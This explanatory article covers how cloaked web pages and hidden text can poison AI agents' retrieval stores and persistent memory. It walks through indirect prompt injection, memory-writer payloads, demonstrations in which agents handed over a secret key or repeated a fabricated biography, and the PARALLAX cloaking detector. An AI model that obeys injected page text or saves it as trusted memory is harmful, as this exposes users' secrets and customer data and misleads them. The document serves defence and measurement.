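# Poisoning of AI agents' memory and retrieval stores by cloaked web pages

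## How web pages enter an AI agent's retrieval store and memory

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks. The model draws on the knowledge stored in its weights during training and on its context window, the text it can process at one time. The context window is cleared at the end of each session, which is a single task or conversation, so developers give agents stores of text that last across sessions. A retrieval store is an indexed collection of passages that the agent can search. Persistent memory consists of the notes, facts and records of past tasks that the agent keeps between sessions.

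Some of the text in these stores comes from the web, where anyone can publish. A false claim or hostile instruction copied from a web page into a store can affect unrelated tasks weeks after the agent read the page. The site can make this harder to notice by cloaking, which means serving agents a page that people never see.

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's support agent that receives a ticket, searches the web for troubleshooting steps and reads a few pages. The agent then saves a short note on what worked, for reuse in later tickets. Suppose the ticket is about a VPN client (the program that connects a laptop to the company's network) that keeps dropping its connection, and one of the pages belongs to an attacker.

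### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues' *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. They split the articles into 21 million chunks of 100 words and ran each chunk through an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. Encoders are trained to give similar embeddings to a question and the passages that help answer it.

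When a question x arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector q(x). The system scores each passage z by the inner product of its embedding d(z) with q(x), multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the question has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a passage at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores (top-k retrieval), and the model reads them along with the question. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 and 10.

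The score measures similarity of content, not whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so a false passage about VPN faults can rank as high as the manufacturer's manual. The store also holds copies. Later edits to Wikipedia did not reach the 2018 passages, and a passage from any web page likewise stays in a store after the site's owner changes or deletes the page. Lewis and colleagues showed that replacing the index updates the system's answers without retraining the model. This is convenient, but it also lets anyone with the ability to change the store alter the system's answers.

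### Forms of persistent memory

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides an agent's memory into three operations. Formation turns material from a task, such as tool outputs and the agent's own reasoning, into candidate entries. Evolution merges entries, resolves conflicts between them and discards those of little use. Retrieval brings entries back into the context. A web page the agent opens is a tool output, so formation can turn its text into candidate entries. How much of the text is kept depends on the form of the memory.

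The simplest form of memory is a log. *From Storage to Experience*, a 2026 survey, defines this raw storage as a set of trajectories, M = {τ₁, …, τ_N}, each the record of one past task. Such a log would contain the troubleshooting page word for word, including any text that a browser does not display.

Other systems keep only extracted facts. In the usual design, as *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) describes it, a program splits a dialogue into windows that each cover a turn, a session or a topic, and a language model with a fixed prompt extracts the key facts from each window. Later the system finds the facts most similar to a new question, much as in RAG, and adds them to the context alongside the question. The memory system Mem0 works on this principle.

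Agents can also write summaries. *Dep-Search* (2026) describes a shift from early systems, which pasted logs of past interactions in front of the prompt, to agents that compress long tasks into structured summaries. Examples include the support agent's note on what worked and the reusable tips that *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) derives from records of past tasks. Rewriting may drop an attacker's text as noise, but it can also strengthen it. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that a summariser can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact, and that a lesson drawn from a poisoned entry may carry more authority than the original when the agent retrieves it.

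Some memory systems link their entries. A-MEM, one of the systems that *Know It, Act on It* (2026) compares, is modeled on the Zettelkasten, a card index whose cards refer to one another. If retrieval follows these links, it can reach a note that the question alone would not have matched.

Some systems load memory in every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes two kinds of such memory: instruction files called CLAUDE.md, which people write, and the agent's own notes, which are indexed in a file called MEMORY.md. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that index, whichever comes first, at the start of each conversation, and the agent opens the more detailed files when it needs them. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, describes an approach between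 loading and searching. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's request) automatically includes an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agents that return stored entries to the model in different ways. Hermes copies its persistent memory into the system prompt when a session starts, so a poisoned entry is present whatever the user asks. OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues also sort memories by content into facts, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures. They consider procedures the most dangerous target because an agent loads a procedure to follow it step by step.

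Despite this exposure, operators would rather secure their agents' memory than switch it off, because it is useful. In Anthropic's April 2026 product announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, one customer whose agents save lessons from every session reports 97% fewer first-pass errors. This is a testimonial in a vendor's post, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Who fills the store

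The operator, the company or person that runs the agent, fills the retrieval store. Staff choose the sites and documents to index, and a program fetches, splits and embeds them, usually before anyone asks a question. The agent adds to its memory as it works. If it searches the web while handling a VPN support ticket, for example, it can store content from whatever page the search engine returns, even though nobody at the company chose that page.

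Hu and colleagues similarly say that RAG has historically drawn on static outside sources while agent memory grows from the agent's own activity, but they add that this distinction has blurred. Both kinds of system use vector indexes and similarity search, and some RAG systems now update their stores as they run. Whether a store is called "RAG" or "memory" is therefore a poor guide to its risk. It is more useful to ask who added a given text and whether anyone could have checked its source beforehand. For example, a company's "knowledge base" is an agent-filled memory if an agent saves every page it reads there.

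In an agent-filled memory, the memory writer selects what to save. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In one, the model that talks to the user also saves memories by calling a tool, as in ChatGPT. In the other, a separate program such as Mem0 reads the conversation and picks out what to keep. With this second design, the model can give the user a normal answer and the separate program can still save the attacker's text afterwards.

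### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of web pages as one sequence of text, so an attacker can use a web page to give an agent commands as well as false information. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone places instructions in content that an agent is likely to read, and the agent treats them as commands. In one test, the team put instructions into a web page's code, where a visitor would not see them, and opened the page beside Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the current page. The hidden instructions changed the chatbot's behaviour.

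Injected text normally stops affecting an agent when the session ends, because it disappears with the session's context. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session of its hosted agents starts with a fresh context by default, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session ends.

Memory removes this protection, and Yang and colleagues give a compact way to see why. They describe an agent's state as a pair (θ, M), where θ stands for the model's weights and M for its memory. An agent without persistent memory begins session j+1 in exactly the state in which it began session j. An agent with memory applies an update after each session:

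M_{j+1} = F(M_j, C_j)

Here C_j is everything that happened in session j, including the pages the agent read, and F is the memory writer. Clearing the context deletes C_j but leaves M_{j+1} intact, including anything F copied into it from the attacker's page.

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an injected instruction can persist in a chatbot's memory. They gave a test chatbot built on GPT-4 a simple store for notes, and an injection led it to save part of the attack there. After a reset, the chatbot behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory. It then followed the attacker's instruction again, which in this harmless version was to talk like a pirate. The demonstration did not measure how often the attack would work. It also relied on the user asking for the memory, which is unnecessary with agents that load their notes automatically.

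### Claims and instructions

A poisoned entry can misinform an agent with a false claim or redirect it with an instruction. In the VPN case, a claim might name a fake repair tool as the manufacturer's official fix, while an instruction might tell the agent to send the text of every new ticket to an outside address. Lin and colleagues describe the same contrast in computer security terms. They treat corrupted information as a problem of data integrity, which becomes a problem of control flow once a retrieved memory overrides the user's request and determines which tools the agent calls.

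False claims can do as much damage as instructions. Dash and colleagues give an example of each. The instruction is an open command to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. The false claim is in a document that describes re-entering one's password at a lookalike helpdesk address as standard procedure for the Wi-Fi. A filter that looks for the language of commands could catch the first text but would miss the second, because it contains no command to the agent. Only someone who knows the real Wi-Fi policy could recognise the document as false.

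The text on a web page can also differ in kind from the memory entry it produces. Pulipaka and colleagues distinguish the payload, wording meant to make the memory writer save something, from the memory the attacker wants saved. An instruction on a page can therefore produce an entry that looks like an ordinary fact, for example that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. Another of their examples, that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address, is phrased as a fact but works as an instruction. Anyone inspecting a memory store has to consider what an entry would cause the agent to do, since this may not be clear from its phrasing.

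### The attacker

Studies of this threat mostly assume an attacker who controls a web page and little else. In Yang and colleagues' study, the attacker can only publish content that the agent may come across. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments, the attacker cannot see the model's weights, the system prompt or the user's stored memories, and cannot write to the store directly. The attacker is also absent from the later sessions in which the memory takes effect. Dash and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot impersonate the user.

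Attackers can still prepare within these limits. Greshake and colleagues note that attackers could use search engine optimisation to get agents to find their pages. Pulipaka and colleagues refined their payloads by trial and error on assistants whose memory they could check, then tested them on others. They assume that an attacker can guess the kinds of questions users will ask later. Questions to a support agent are easy to guess, since VPN faults are much the same everywhere.

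Other studies assume an attacker with more access. Lin and colleagues classify attacks by access and separate AgentPoison, whose attacker can write to the stored corpus, from attacks that work only through web pages the agent visits. Success rates measured with direct write access are little help in estimating how likely a web page is to enter the store. The number of users also matters. Dash and colleagues exclude memories that several people share, whereas the support agent's notes serve the whole company, so one employee's ticket can expose another's.

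### The five steps

A poisoned page has to pass through four steps to do harm, and the defender's repair work makes a fifth.

1. **Serving.** The agent requests the page and the site returns it, either in the version that everyone gets or in one meant for agents.
2. **Storage.** The memory writer, or the operator's indexing program in the case of a retrieval store, turns part of the page into an entry. The support agent resolves the VPN ticket and saves its note, which now includes the attacker's text.
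3. **Retrieval.** Days later another employee opens a different ticket, and the note enters the agent's context.
4. **Use.** The agent acts on the note. In Yang and colleagues' scenario it copies parts of the new ticket, which may contain secrets or customer data, into a request to an outside address.
5. **Finding and removal.** Someone notices, traces the behaviour to the note, and deletes the note together with whatever the agent has since derived from it.

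Pulipaka and colleagues express the middle three steps as a product of indicators, each equal to 1 if the step succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a single failure stops the attack. Researchers therefore measure a write rate, a retrieval rate and a use rate, which can differ widely. *Bad Memory in Agents*, an evaluation of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, found that it was hard to use outside content to make an agent overwrite its own memory files. Payloads already in those files, however, reliably attacked current and future sessions. An operator who tested only whether a web page could plant a note might conclude that such an agent was safe, even though it had little protection against a note that arrived by another route.

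Lin and colleagues divide the cycle more finely, into six phases. They separate writing from storage and add a phase for the spread of poisoned content between agents and users. Their cycle begins when content enters memory, after a machine the attacker controls has already served the page. The operator's records contain only the copy that the agent received.

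## Checking whether a website shows AI agents a different page

If an operator finds a suspicious note in an agent's memory and opens the source page in a browser, a cloaking site will send a harmless version. To detect the cloaking, the operator has to request the page both as an agent and as a browser and compare the copies. This is hard because many pages change slightly on every load and because a site can recognise an agent in several ways.

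### How a site recognises an agent

A web server can learn a good deal about the sender of a request before it responds. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) sort these signals into four classes: the declared name, the network address, the technical fingerprint of the connection and browser, and behaviour over time.

A browser or bot sends its name in a line called the User-Agent header. OpenAI's fetchers use the name ChatGPT-User when they visit a page in response to a person's question and GPTBot when they collect training data. Anthropic's equivalents are Claude-User and ClaudeBot. Other software can send the same names, and an agent can identify itself as Chrome. Wenger (2026) notes that existing ways of identifying AI companies' scrapers rely partly on voluntary disclosure by the companies.

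A network address is harder to fake. AI companies publish the address ranges that their fetchers use, so a site can check whether a visitor calling itself Claude-User really connects from Anthropic. A fetcher that passes this check, or that proves its identity with a cryptographic signature, is a verified fetcher. Even if a visitor doesn't identify itself, an address in a data centre suggests that it is software rather than a person at home.

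Part of the fingerprint is the list of encryption methods that a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection. The contents and order of that list vary between programs. A site can also test whether the visitor runs JavaScript, which the major AI companies' crawlers do not. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, adds that browser automation libraries often leave traces that a script on the page can read.

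In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how much these signals reveal. They built a website that logged connections, request headers, clicks and keystrokes, and had six agents carry out the same short tasks on it 30 times each. Human visitors and three conventional crawlers served as a baseline. Every request from the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents identified the browser as headless, meaning that it runs without a visible window, and omitted the preferred language that ordinary browsers state. These three agents looked almost the same at the network level but could be told apart by their typing and mouse movements. A classifier that combined all the signals identified every agent correctly.

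That perfect score comes from one site and one set of tasks, so it probably overstates what a site could do with unfamiliar traffic. After only three requests, the classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of its identifications that are right with the share of visits it catches, was just over 60%. A cloaking site has an easier task because it only has to tell agents from people, and the first request already contains signs of a headless browser. An agent can therefore be easy to recognise even if it stops declaring its name.

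### Hidden text and the missing witness

A cloaking site sends the text only to agents, so a visitor can't find it by viewing the page's source. Viewing the source does reveal hidden text, the technique Greshake and colleagues used against Bing Chat, because everyone receives that text in the page's code.

The text in the agent's copy can be fully visible, such as a normal-looking paragraph that names a fake repair tool for the VPN client. Software that strips undisplayed text before the agent reads a page would not remove that paragraph, and it misses some hidden text too. An attacker can also put hidden instructions only in the agent's copy, so that the two versions look identical on a screen.

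Websites used cloaking against search engines long before AI agents existed. The Hacker News describes search-engine cloaking as showing users one version of a page and search crawlers another to manipulate rankings. People who clicked on a cloaked result saw the human version and could notice that it did not match the search listing. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent's user does not get this chance, because the agent reads the page and the user receives only its answer. A user who follows a link to the source gets the human version, which may look sound.

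When an agent has persistent memory, the user is even less able to report what the page showed it, because the agent may have read the page weeks earlier while working on a colleague's ticket.

### Two small demonstrations

Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, proposed an attack in which a site recognises an agent and sends it either hidden instructions or a different page. To test this, Zychlinski built an internal website with documentation for programmers. People who opened the site saw the documentation, but agents received a page with instructions to authenticate first by supplying a secret key stored on the user's machine. Zychlinski tried the attack on Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it succeeded with all three.

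Zychlinski does not report the number of attempts, and the test had no control in which the same demand appeared on a page that people could see. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of cloaking from the agents' general tendency to hand over a key. Cloaking does hide the demand from people, so a developer who checked the documentation would have found nothing wrong. Zychlinski also suggests that a cloaked page could poison a retrieval store or memory, but did not test this.

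Two months later, the security company SPLX tried the idea on commercial products. *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes SPLX's website for an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane. The site served a conventional portfolio to ordinary browsers, but served visitors that declared themselves as AI agents a profile of a "Notorious Product Saboteur" with made-up project failures and ethical violations. Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, repeated the hostile version, as did other AI tools. Neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity, an AI search engine, flagged any inconsistency.

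For its other test, SPLX wrote a job posting and five fictional résumés, each on its own page, and asked Atlas to score the candidates out of 100. The server sent AI visitors a version of one candidate's résumé with inflated titles and extra claims of leadership. She scored 88 and came first. When SPLX gave the same model downloaded copies of the résumés as human visitors saw them, she scored 26 and came last.

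Both the résumé and the way the model received it changed between these runs, but the other four candidates' scores stayed exactly the same, so the résumé probably caused the difference. Still, SPLX reports only one ranking per condition, for one job, and it sells AI security products. A model can also be expected to give a better résumé a higher score. The useful finding is that these products didn't compare the agent's copy of the page with the one a person would see. Neither SPLX nor Zychlinski tried to measure how often real sites show agents a different page.

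### How PARALLAX separates cloaking from ordinary change

Chen and colleagues built a measurement system, PARALLAX, to check whether websites show AI agents different pages. It has to solve two problems with simply comparing the page an agent gets to the page a browser gets. Pages change on their own because of timestamps, rotating adverts and trial versions shown to random visitors. An agent and a browser also usually differ in several ways at once, such as name, software and address, so the comparison can't show which difference the site reacted to.

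PARALLAX deals with the second problem by changing only the name the client gives. In the main test, one program on a university network fetched each page under 16 identities, including Chrome, Firefox, the main AI companies' bots, Google's and Bing's search crawlers, and a made-up research bot that no site could know. The program imitated Chrome's connection fingerprint throughout, so only the User-Agent line differed, except that one Chrome client also asked for pages in Markdown, a plain-text format that language models read easily.

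To measure how much the page changes on its own, PARALLAX fetches it as Chrome at the start, at the end, and at a random point in between. It also fetches the page once as each of the other 15 identities, in random order, with two seconds between requests. Each page takes 18 requests and about a minute.

The comparison works on the page's main text, which PARALLAX breaks into overlapping runs of five words called shingles. The distance between two copies A and B is

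δ(A, B) = 1 − (number of shingles in both) / (number of shingles in either)

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no shingles in common have a distance of 1. If two copies contain 100 distinct shingles in total and share 94 of them, the distance is 0.06.

Call the first and last Chrome copies r₁ and r₂, and the agent's copy p. The page's natural change is v = δ(r₁, r₂). The agent's displacement is

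Δ = min(δ(r₁, p), δ(r₂, p)) − v

Suppose the agent's copy is at a distance of 0.34 from the first browser copy and 0.31 from the last, and the two browser copies are 0.06 apart. The displacement is 0.31 − 0.06 = 0.25, well above the threshold of 0.05, so PARALLAX flags the page as altered. The formula uses the smaller distance because a site may update a page between the two browser copies. An agent's copy from before the update will then resemble the first browser copy, and one from after it will resemble the last. PARALLAX should not flag the page in either case.

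Displacement often misses short additions. A 20-word instruction at the end of a 2,000-word page changes the distance by only about 0.01. PARALLAX therefore also computes an excess. It counts the tokens (words or parts of words) in sentences that appear in the agent's copy but in neither Chrome copy, then subtracts the number that a page normally gains between two Chrome fetches. The count covers hidden text and code comments as well as visible text. The threshold for the excess was 8 tokens for stable pages and rose to 16 for some of the more changeable ones. PARALLAX flags a page if either the displacement or the excess is too high.

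PARALLAX uses the remaining Chrome fetch to set the thresholds, computing its displacement and excess as if it were an agent. If a site treats agents and browsers alike, the agent's numbers should follow the same distribution as this extra browser's, since both took a random place in the order. Chen and colleagues chose thresholds that would flag the extra browser on at most 1% of sites, with a minimum displacement threshold of 0.05. They fitted the thresholds on half of the sites and checked them on the other half, where the false-alarm rate was 0.9%.

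The researchers also planted changes in test pages on their own server. PARALLAX found 97% of the changes and raised no alarm on unmodified pages. Displacement alone would have found 25%, and excess alone 89%. The planted instructions used phrasings that the detector already looked for, so its recall on unfamiliar wording is less certain.

### What the sweep of popular sites found

Chen and colleagues ran PARALLAX on the 10,000 highest-ranked domains in the 18 October 2026 version of Tranco, a list of popular websites. Many of these host no ordinary web page or share a site with another domain, which left 4,705 distinct sites. The table gives the share of these sites that refused each identity or sent it altered text, compared with Chrome.

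| Declared name | Refused (% of sites) | Altered text (% of sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (extra fetch) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Firefox | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| GPTBot | 26.2 | 4.3 |
| Googlebot | 21.6 | 5.3 |

Refusal was much more common than alteration. Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that carry traffic between websites and their visitors, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals of AI bots. Site owners seldom announced the refusals in robots.txt, the file that tells bots where they may go. When the AI companies' on-demand fetchers were refused, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not exclude them.

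Most of these sites were refusing visitors that used an agent's name without proving their identity. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from a published address, to request 180 pages that had turned away their own imitation of Claude-User. It retrieved 77% of them. The fetcher itself declined another 14%, for reasons such as a robots.txt rule, and sites blocked only 2%. An operator that runs its own agent under an AI company's name can therefore expect far more refusals than the company gets.

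A refusal can also affect what an agent learns. Chen and colleagues had six open-weight language models answer questions from different copies of a page, and another model judged whether a user would get materially different information from the answers. Two Chrome copies of the same page led to different answers in up to 25% of cases. When the agent had received a refusal, the share was 83 to 100 percentage points higher. A refused agent may look for its answer on another site, and attackers have a strong incentive to let agents into theirs.

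ChatGPT-User received altered text on 4.6% of sites, but the unknown bot also received it on 2.9%, so most of the alteration was not specific to AI. Many sites send a shorter or simpler page to any visitor that is not a familiar browser. Subtracting the unknown bot's rate leaves between 0.3 and 1.7 percentage points specific to AI names, depending on the name. Some of these AI-specific changes were also harmless, such as pages that a site had assembled in advance for crawlers that do not run JavaScript.

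Changes a site makes for harmless reasons can still alter an agent's answer. When a site had cut text from the agent's copy, the share of pages with materially different answers was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than between two Chrome copies. When it had replaced text, the share was 31 to 60 points higher.

Text written for AI systems and withheld from browsers was very rare. Chen and colleagues reviewed the candidates by hand and found it on four sites. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, served AI bots sponsored content from a bank that neither people nor Googlebot received. Nothing on these sites resembled Zychlinski's demand for a key or SPLX's false biography. Their absence is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because popular sites have a reputation to protect and an attacker can register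 a new domain that is on no popularity list.

Sites more often address AI systems in public files that few people open. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page to Chrome, 17% published an llms.txt file, which describes a site for language models. On about 70 sites, the file included instructions on how to describe the site, which sources to prefer or which of its products to recommend. Chen and colleagues tested 66 such instructions. Across six models, 56.9% of answers matched the instruction when it was present and 50.0% after the team removed it. A system prompt that marked the file as untrusted data lowered both percentages but left the gap almost unchanged, at 6.7 points. Publishing these instructions is not cloaking, and comparing copies of a page would not reveal them.

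### The TIME advertisements

Chen and colleagues do not name the news publisher, but they match it to a report about TIME magazine, which had announced the practice itself. In July 2026, Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported that the magazine had begun converting its pages to Markdown in June with Mobian, an advertising technology company, and was now selling ad space in them. The first buyers included Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute. Their ads were questions and answers about the advertiser, labeled "sponsored content".

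TIME uses its method openly, but the commercial reasoning resembles an attacker's. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday that influencing ChatGPT means influencing "potentially all of ChatGPT", whereas an ad shown to a person influences only that person.

Two developers then examined what the site sent. For *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, Schmalbach (2026) requested one health article repeatedly from the same machine, changing only the User-Agent line. Requests identifying as Chrome, Safari or Googlebot returned about 303,000 bytes of ordinary web page, while those identifying as ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot or OpenAI's search crawler returned 13,409 bytes of Markdown. That article carried no ad, but TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025 did. The version for ClaudeBot contained questions and answers about Ally Bank, which the version for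 people did not mention. According to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*, The Register later reproduced the findings with tools that simulate crawlers.

The reports disagree on whether TIME blocks GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, which shows how easily such a test can go wrong. Schmalbach found that TIME blocked both. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, first got the same result using the command-line program curl, and worked out a plausible business reason for it. Lane then sent the same names from a different program and received the Markdown pages, including the ads. Lane ruled out the request headers and concluded that TIME's traffic filter was rejecting curl's connection fingerprint whenever it came with a bot's name. The later sweep by Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. Their program imitated Chrome's fingerprint, and TIME served its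 agent page to every AI name they tried.

Lane also found that about a quarter of the pages carried an ad, which came before the journalism and made up between 41% and 70% of the page's bytes. The ad is labeled only at the top, so the label can be lost when a retrieval system splits the page into chunks. One ad was 20 kilobytes long. Split into 100-word passages, as Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia, it would fill twenty or more. Only the first would carry the label, and the rest would enter the store as statements from time.com.

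Perplexity, which licenses TIME's content, called the ads deceptive. TIME's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, rejects this. In The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), he calls the format the most transparent way to present information to a crawler. The label makes TIME's case very different from SPLX's fake biography, but it is addressed to the agent, so the user learns of it only if the agent passes it on.

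Howard also told The Media Copilot that some TIME articles get more visits from AI services than citations in AI answers, and concluded that the services must be storing what they fetch. This is possible, but a citation count that misses some answers would produce the same pattern. The developers' tests show what TIME sent to agents, but not whether any agent stored the ads or changed a recommendation because of them.

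### What a comparison can miss

PARALLAX compares text, so it misses a swapped image, a changed link, or a different price if the extracted text stays the same. It also misses many small cuts. When Chen and colleagues removed a tenth of a test page's text, it detected the change 42% of the time. An attacker could use such a cut to delete a warning from otherwise accurate instructions.

The main test cannot detect cloaking that doesn't depend on the declared name. Every identity used the same program and connection, so a site that recognised agents by their fingerprint or mouse movements would have sent all of them the same page. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the sweep with full browsers and from other networks, but they compared text only within each set-up, because running a page's scripts changes its text, whoever requests it.

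Cloaking reserved for verified fetchers is the hardest kind for an outsider to find. Nobody outside Anthropic can send a request from Anthropic's addresses, so an imitation of Claude-User may receive the page shown to humans while the real fetcher receives something else. Chen and colleagues therefore describe their alteration rates as lower bounds for such cloaking. Anthropic could run the same comparison from its own network. An operator who uses Anthropic's fetcher can fetch a page with it and compare the result with a browser's copy, as the team did for 326 URLs.

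Finding no difference between the agent and browser versions of a page also doesn't show that the page is safe. PARALLAX's word list for text directed at AI matched pages on 77 sites, and 76 of those sites sent the same text to browsers. If an attacker publishes a false VPN guide and shows it to every visitor, the guide will pass every test for cloaking.

### Signed identity

Because of these refusals, Chen and colleagues recommend signed requests. An agent's operator signs each request with a private key, and the site checks the signature against a public key. Any operator could then prove who it is without owning a published range of addresses. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, issued a draft of such a scheme in September 2026.

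Signatures would stop impostors from using a known agent's name and would probably reduce refusals, but they do not oblige a site to send agents the page that people see. A dishonest site could even use a valid signature as a more reliable cue for cloaking, and signatures would prevent testers from imitating agents as they do now. Rules for this traffic so far cover how bots behave. Cloudflare, for example, has begun scoring verified bots on whether they obey site rules (Rijo, 2026, *DeepSeek sets a $0.75 web search price as Cloudflare grades bots*).

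Zychlinski recommends nearly the opposite, that agents vary their fingerprints and blend in with human visitors. This would make cloaking harder and improve access. When Chen and colleagues' program declared itself as Chrome, 61% of the refusals it met under AI names disappeared. They present this as a disadvantage of honest identification that signatures should remove. They do not advise agents to impersonate browsers, since sites could then no longer set rules for agents. An operator can avoid choosing between openness and disguise by letting the agent identify itself openly and fetching a second copy of the page as a browser for comparison.

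### A checking procedure and its cost

Chen and colleagues suggest that services which answer questions from the web should run this check routinely and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy, but they have not tested it as a defence. For an agent with persistent memory, it makes sense to run the check just before the memory writer saves anything, so that agent-only text can be held for review. The check at least doubles the number of fetches, so an operator may want to limit it to pages that supply procedures, contact details or software downloads.

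The following procedure for auditing pages that an agent has already used combines PARALLAX's method with the precautions that Lane recommends.

1. Fetch the page as a browser, then as the agent, then as a browser again, from the same machine and with the same program. Add a third browser fetch at a random point between the first and last. Leave two seconds between requests.
2. Extract the text from each copy, including hidden text and code comments, and compute the displacement and the excess.
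3. Set thresholds from the extra browser fetches. This takes several hundred pages, since a false-alarm rate of 1% cannot be estimated from twenty. With fewer pages, PARALLAX's values of 0.05 for displacement and 8 to 16 tokens for excess are a reasonable start.
4. Repeat the test on flagged pages with a second, unrelated program. If the programs disagree, the site may be reacting to the software rather than to the agent's name.
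5. Test the flagged pages again a few days later. In Chen and colleagues' sweep, 90% of the alterations for AI names recurred after four to five days, but only 5 of the 41 pages that the extra browser fetch had flagged by chance did so.
6. Have the deployed agent fetch the page at the same time as a browser, and compare those copies too. This is the only step that can reveal cloaking reserved for a verified fetcher.
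7. Read the text that only the agent received. Automatic detection is not enough here, since three of the four sites with agent-only text came to light only through manual review.

The check takes little computing time, and most of the work is in reading the flagged text. PARALLAX's full version, with 15 identities besides Chrome, covered 19,678 pages in about two hours on one 16-core machine because it visited thousands of sites in parallel. The analysis took about two hours of processor time. With a single agent name, step 1 needs four requests and roughly ten seconds per page.

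The check isn't worth running without the repeated browser fetches. Chen and colleagues tried comparing the first Chrome copy of each page with each later copy, without allowing for ordinary changes. This flagged 7.2% of sites even when the later visitor was also Chrome, because headlines, listings and adverts had changed in the meantime. When the later visitor identified itself as an AI agent, it flagged only slightly more, 7.7% to 8.9%.

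With calibrated thresholds, ChatGPT-User would set off about 46 alarms per 1,000 sites, around nine of them by chance. Most of the others would come from sites that send plainer pages to any bot. At the rate found among popular sites, about one of the 1,000 would send AI systems text that was written for them and that people do not receive.

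## How a few web pages can corrupt a retrieval store

A company that builds a retrieval store from the web runs a program over a list of pages, often thousands at a time. Usually nobody reads the text before it enters the store. The program works in six steps, and the company's choices at each step affect how easily an attacker can add text to the store.

| Step | What the operator chooses | What lets poison in |
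|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Which addresses to visit, and under what name | An attacker owns or edits a listed page, or serves the fetcher a cloaked version |
| Text extraction | The software that turns a page's code into plain text | The extractor keeps text that a browser hides |
| Splitting | The length of each chunk and how far chunks overlap | A chunk can separate a claim from the label or context that would expose it |
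| Embedding | The encoder | An attacker can write text whose embedding is close to that of a likely question |
| Indexing | What to record beside each passage, such as its address and date | A search ranks passages by similarity, whatever their source |
| Refresh | How often to fetch again, and whether new copies replace old ones | The store keeps an old poisoned copy or fetches a new one |

The list of addresses is the operator's main control, but even a careful list includes pages that outsiders can change. *DenialRAG* (2026) names Wikipedia edits, indexed web pages and search engine manipulation as public routes into a store, and company wikis, shared documentation and imported third-party material as private ones. A store for VPN support might draw on the manufacturer's manual, a few technology blogs and a user forum, and an attacker needs access to only one of them.

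### How hidden text survives extraction

A web page's HTML contains its text, and its CSS tells a browser how to display that text. CSS can hide a paragraph completely, colour it white on a white background or shrink it to a single pixel. Many extractors collect the text from the HTML and ignore the CSS, so they include hidden paragraphs along with the rest, and nothing in the index shows which paragraphs were hidden.

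In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) ran a test with a fake council page about bin collections. The page listed a subscription at £52 and contained six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden. The extractor dropped the one in a code comment and the one in an image's alt text, which describes the image for people who cannot see it. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text, including one to tell the user that the subscription was free.

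In all three of Saxton's set-ups, the agents gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. However, they read the instructions with the rest of the page where Saxton had put them. An indexing program would have stored the instructions and the collection days in chunks, and a model that later retrieved one of those chunks would have seen it without the rest of the page.

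Extractors also differ in what they keep. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) used software that kept alt text. The researchers built a store of 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, with instructions planted in five kinds of places. They then tried two ways of cleaning pages before indexing. Sanitising removes hidden elements and risky attributes from the HTML. Normalising converts the text to a standard form without invisible characters. The table shows how often the models followed a planted instruction.

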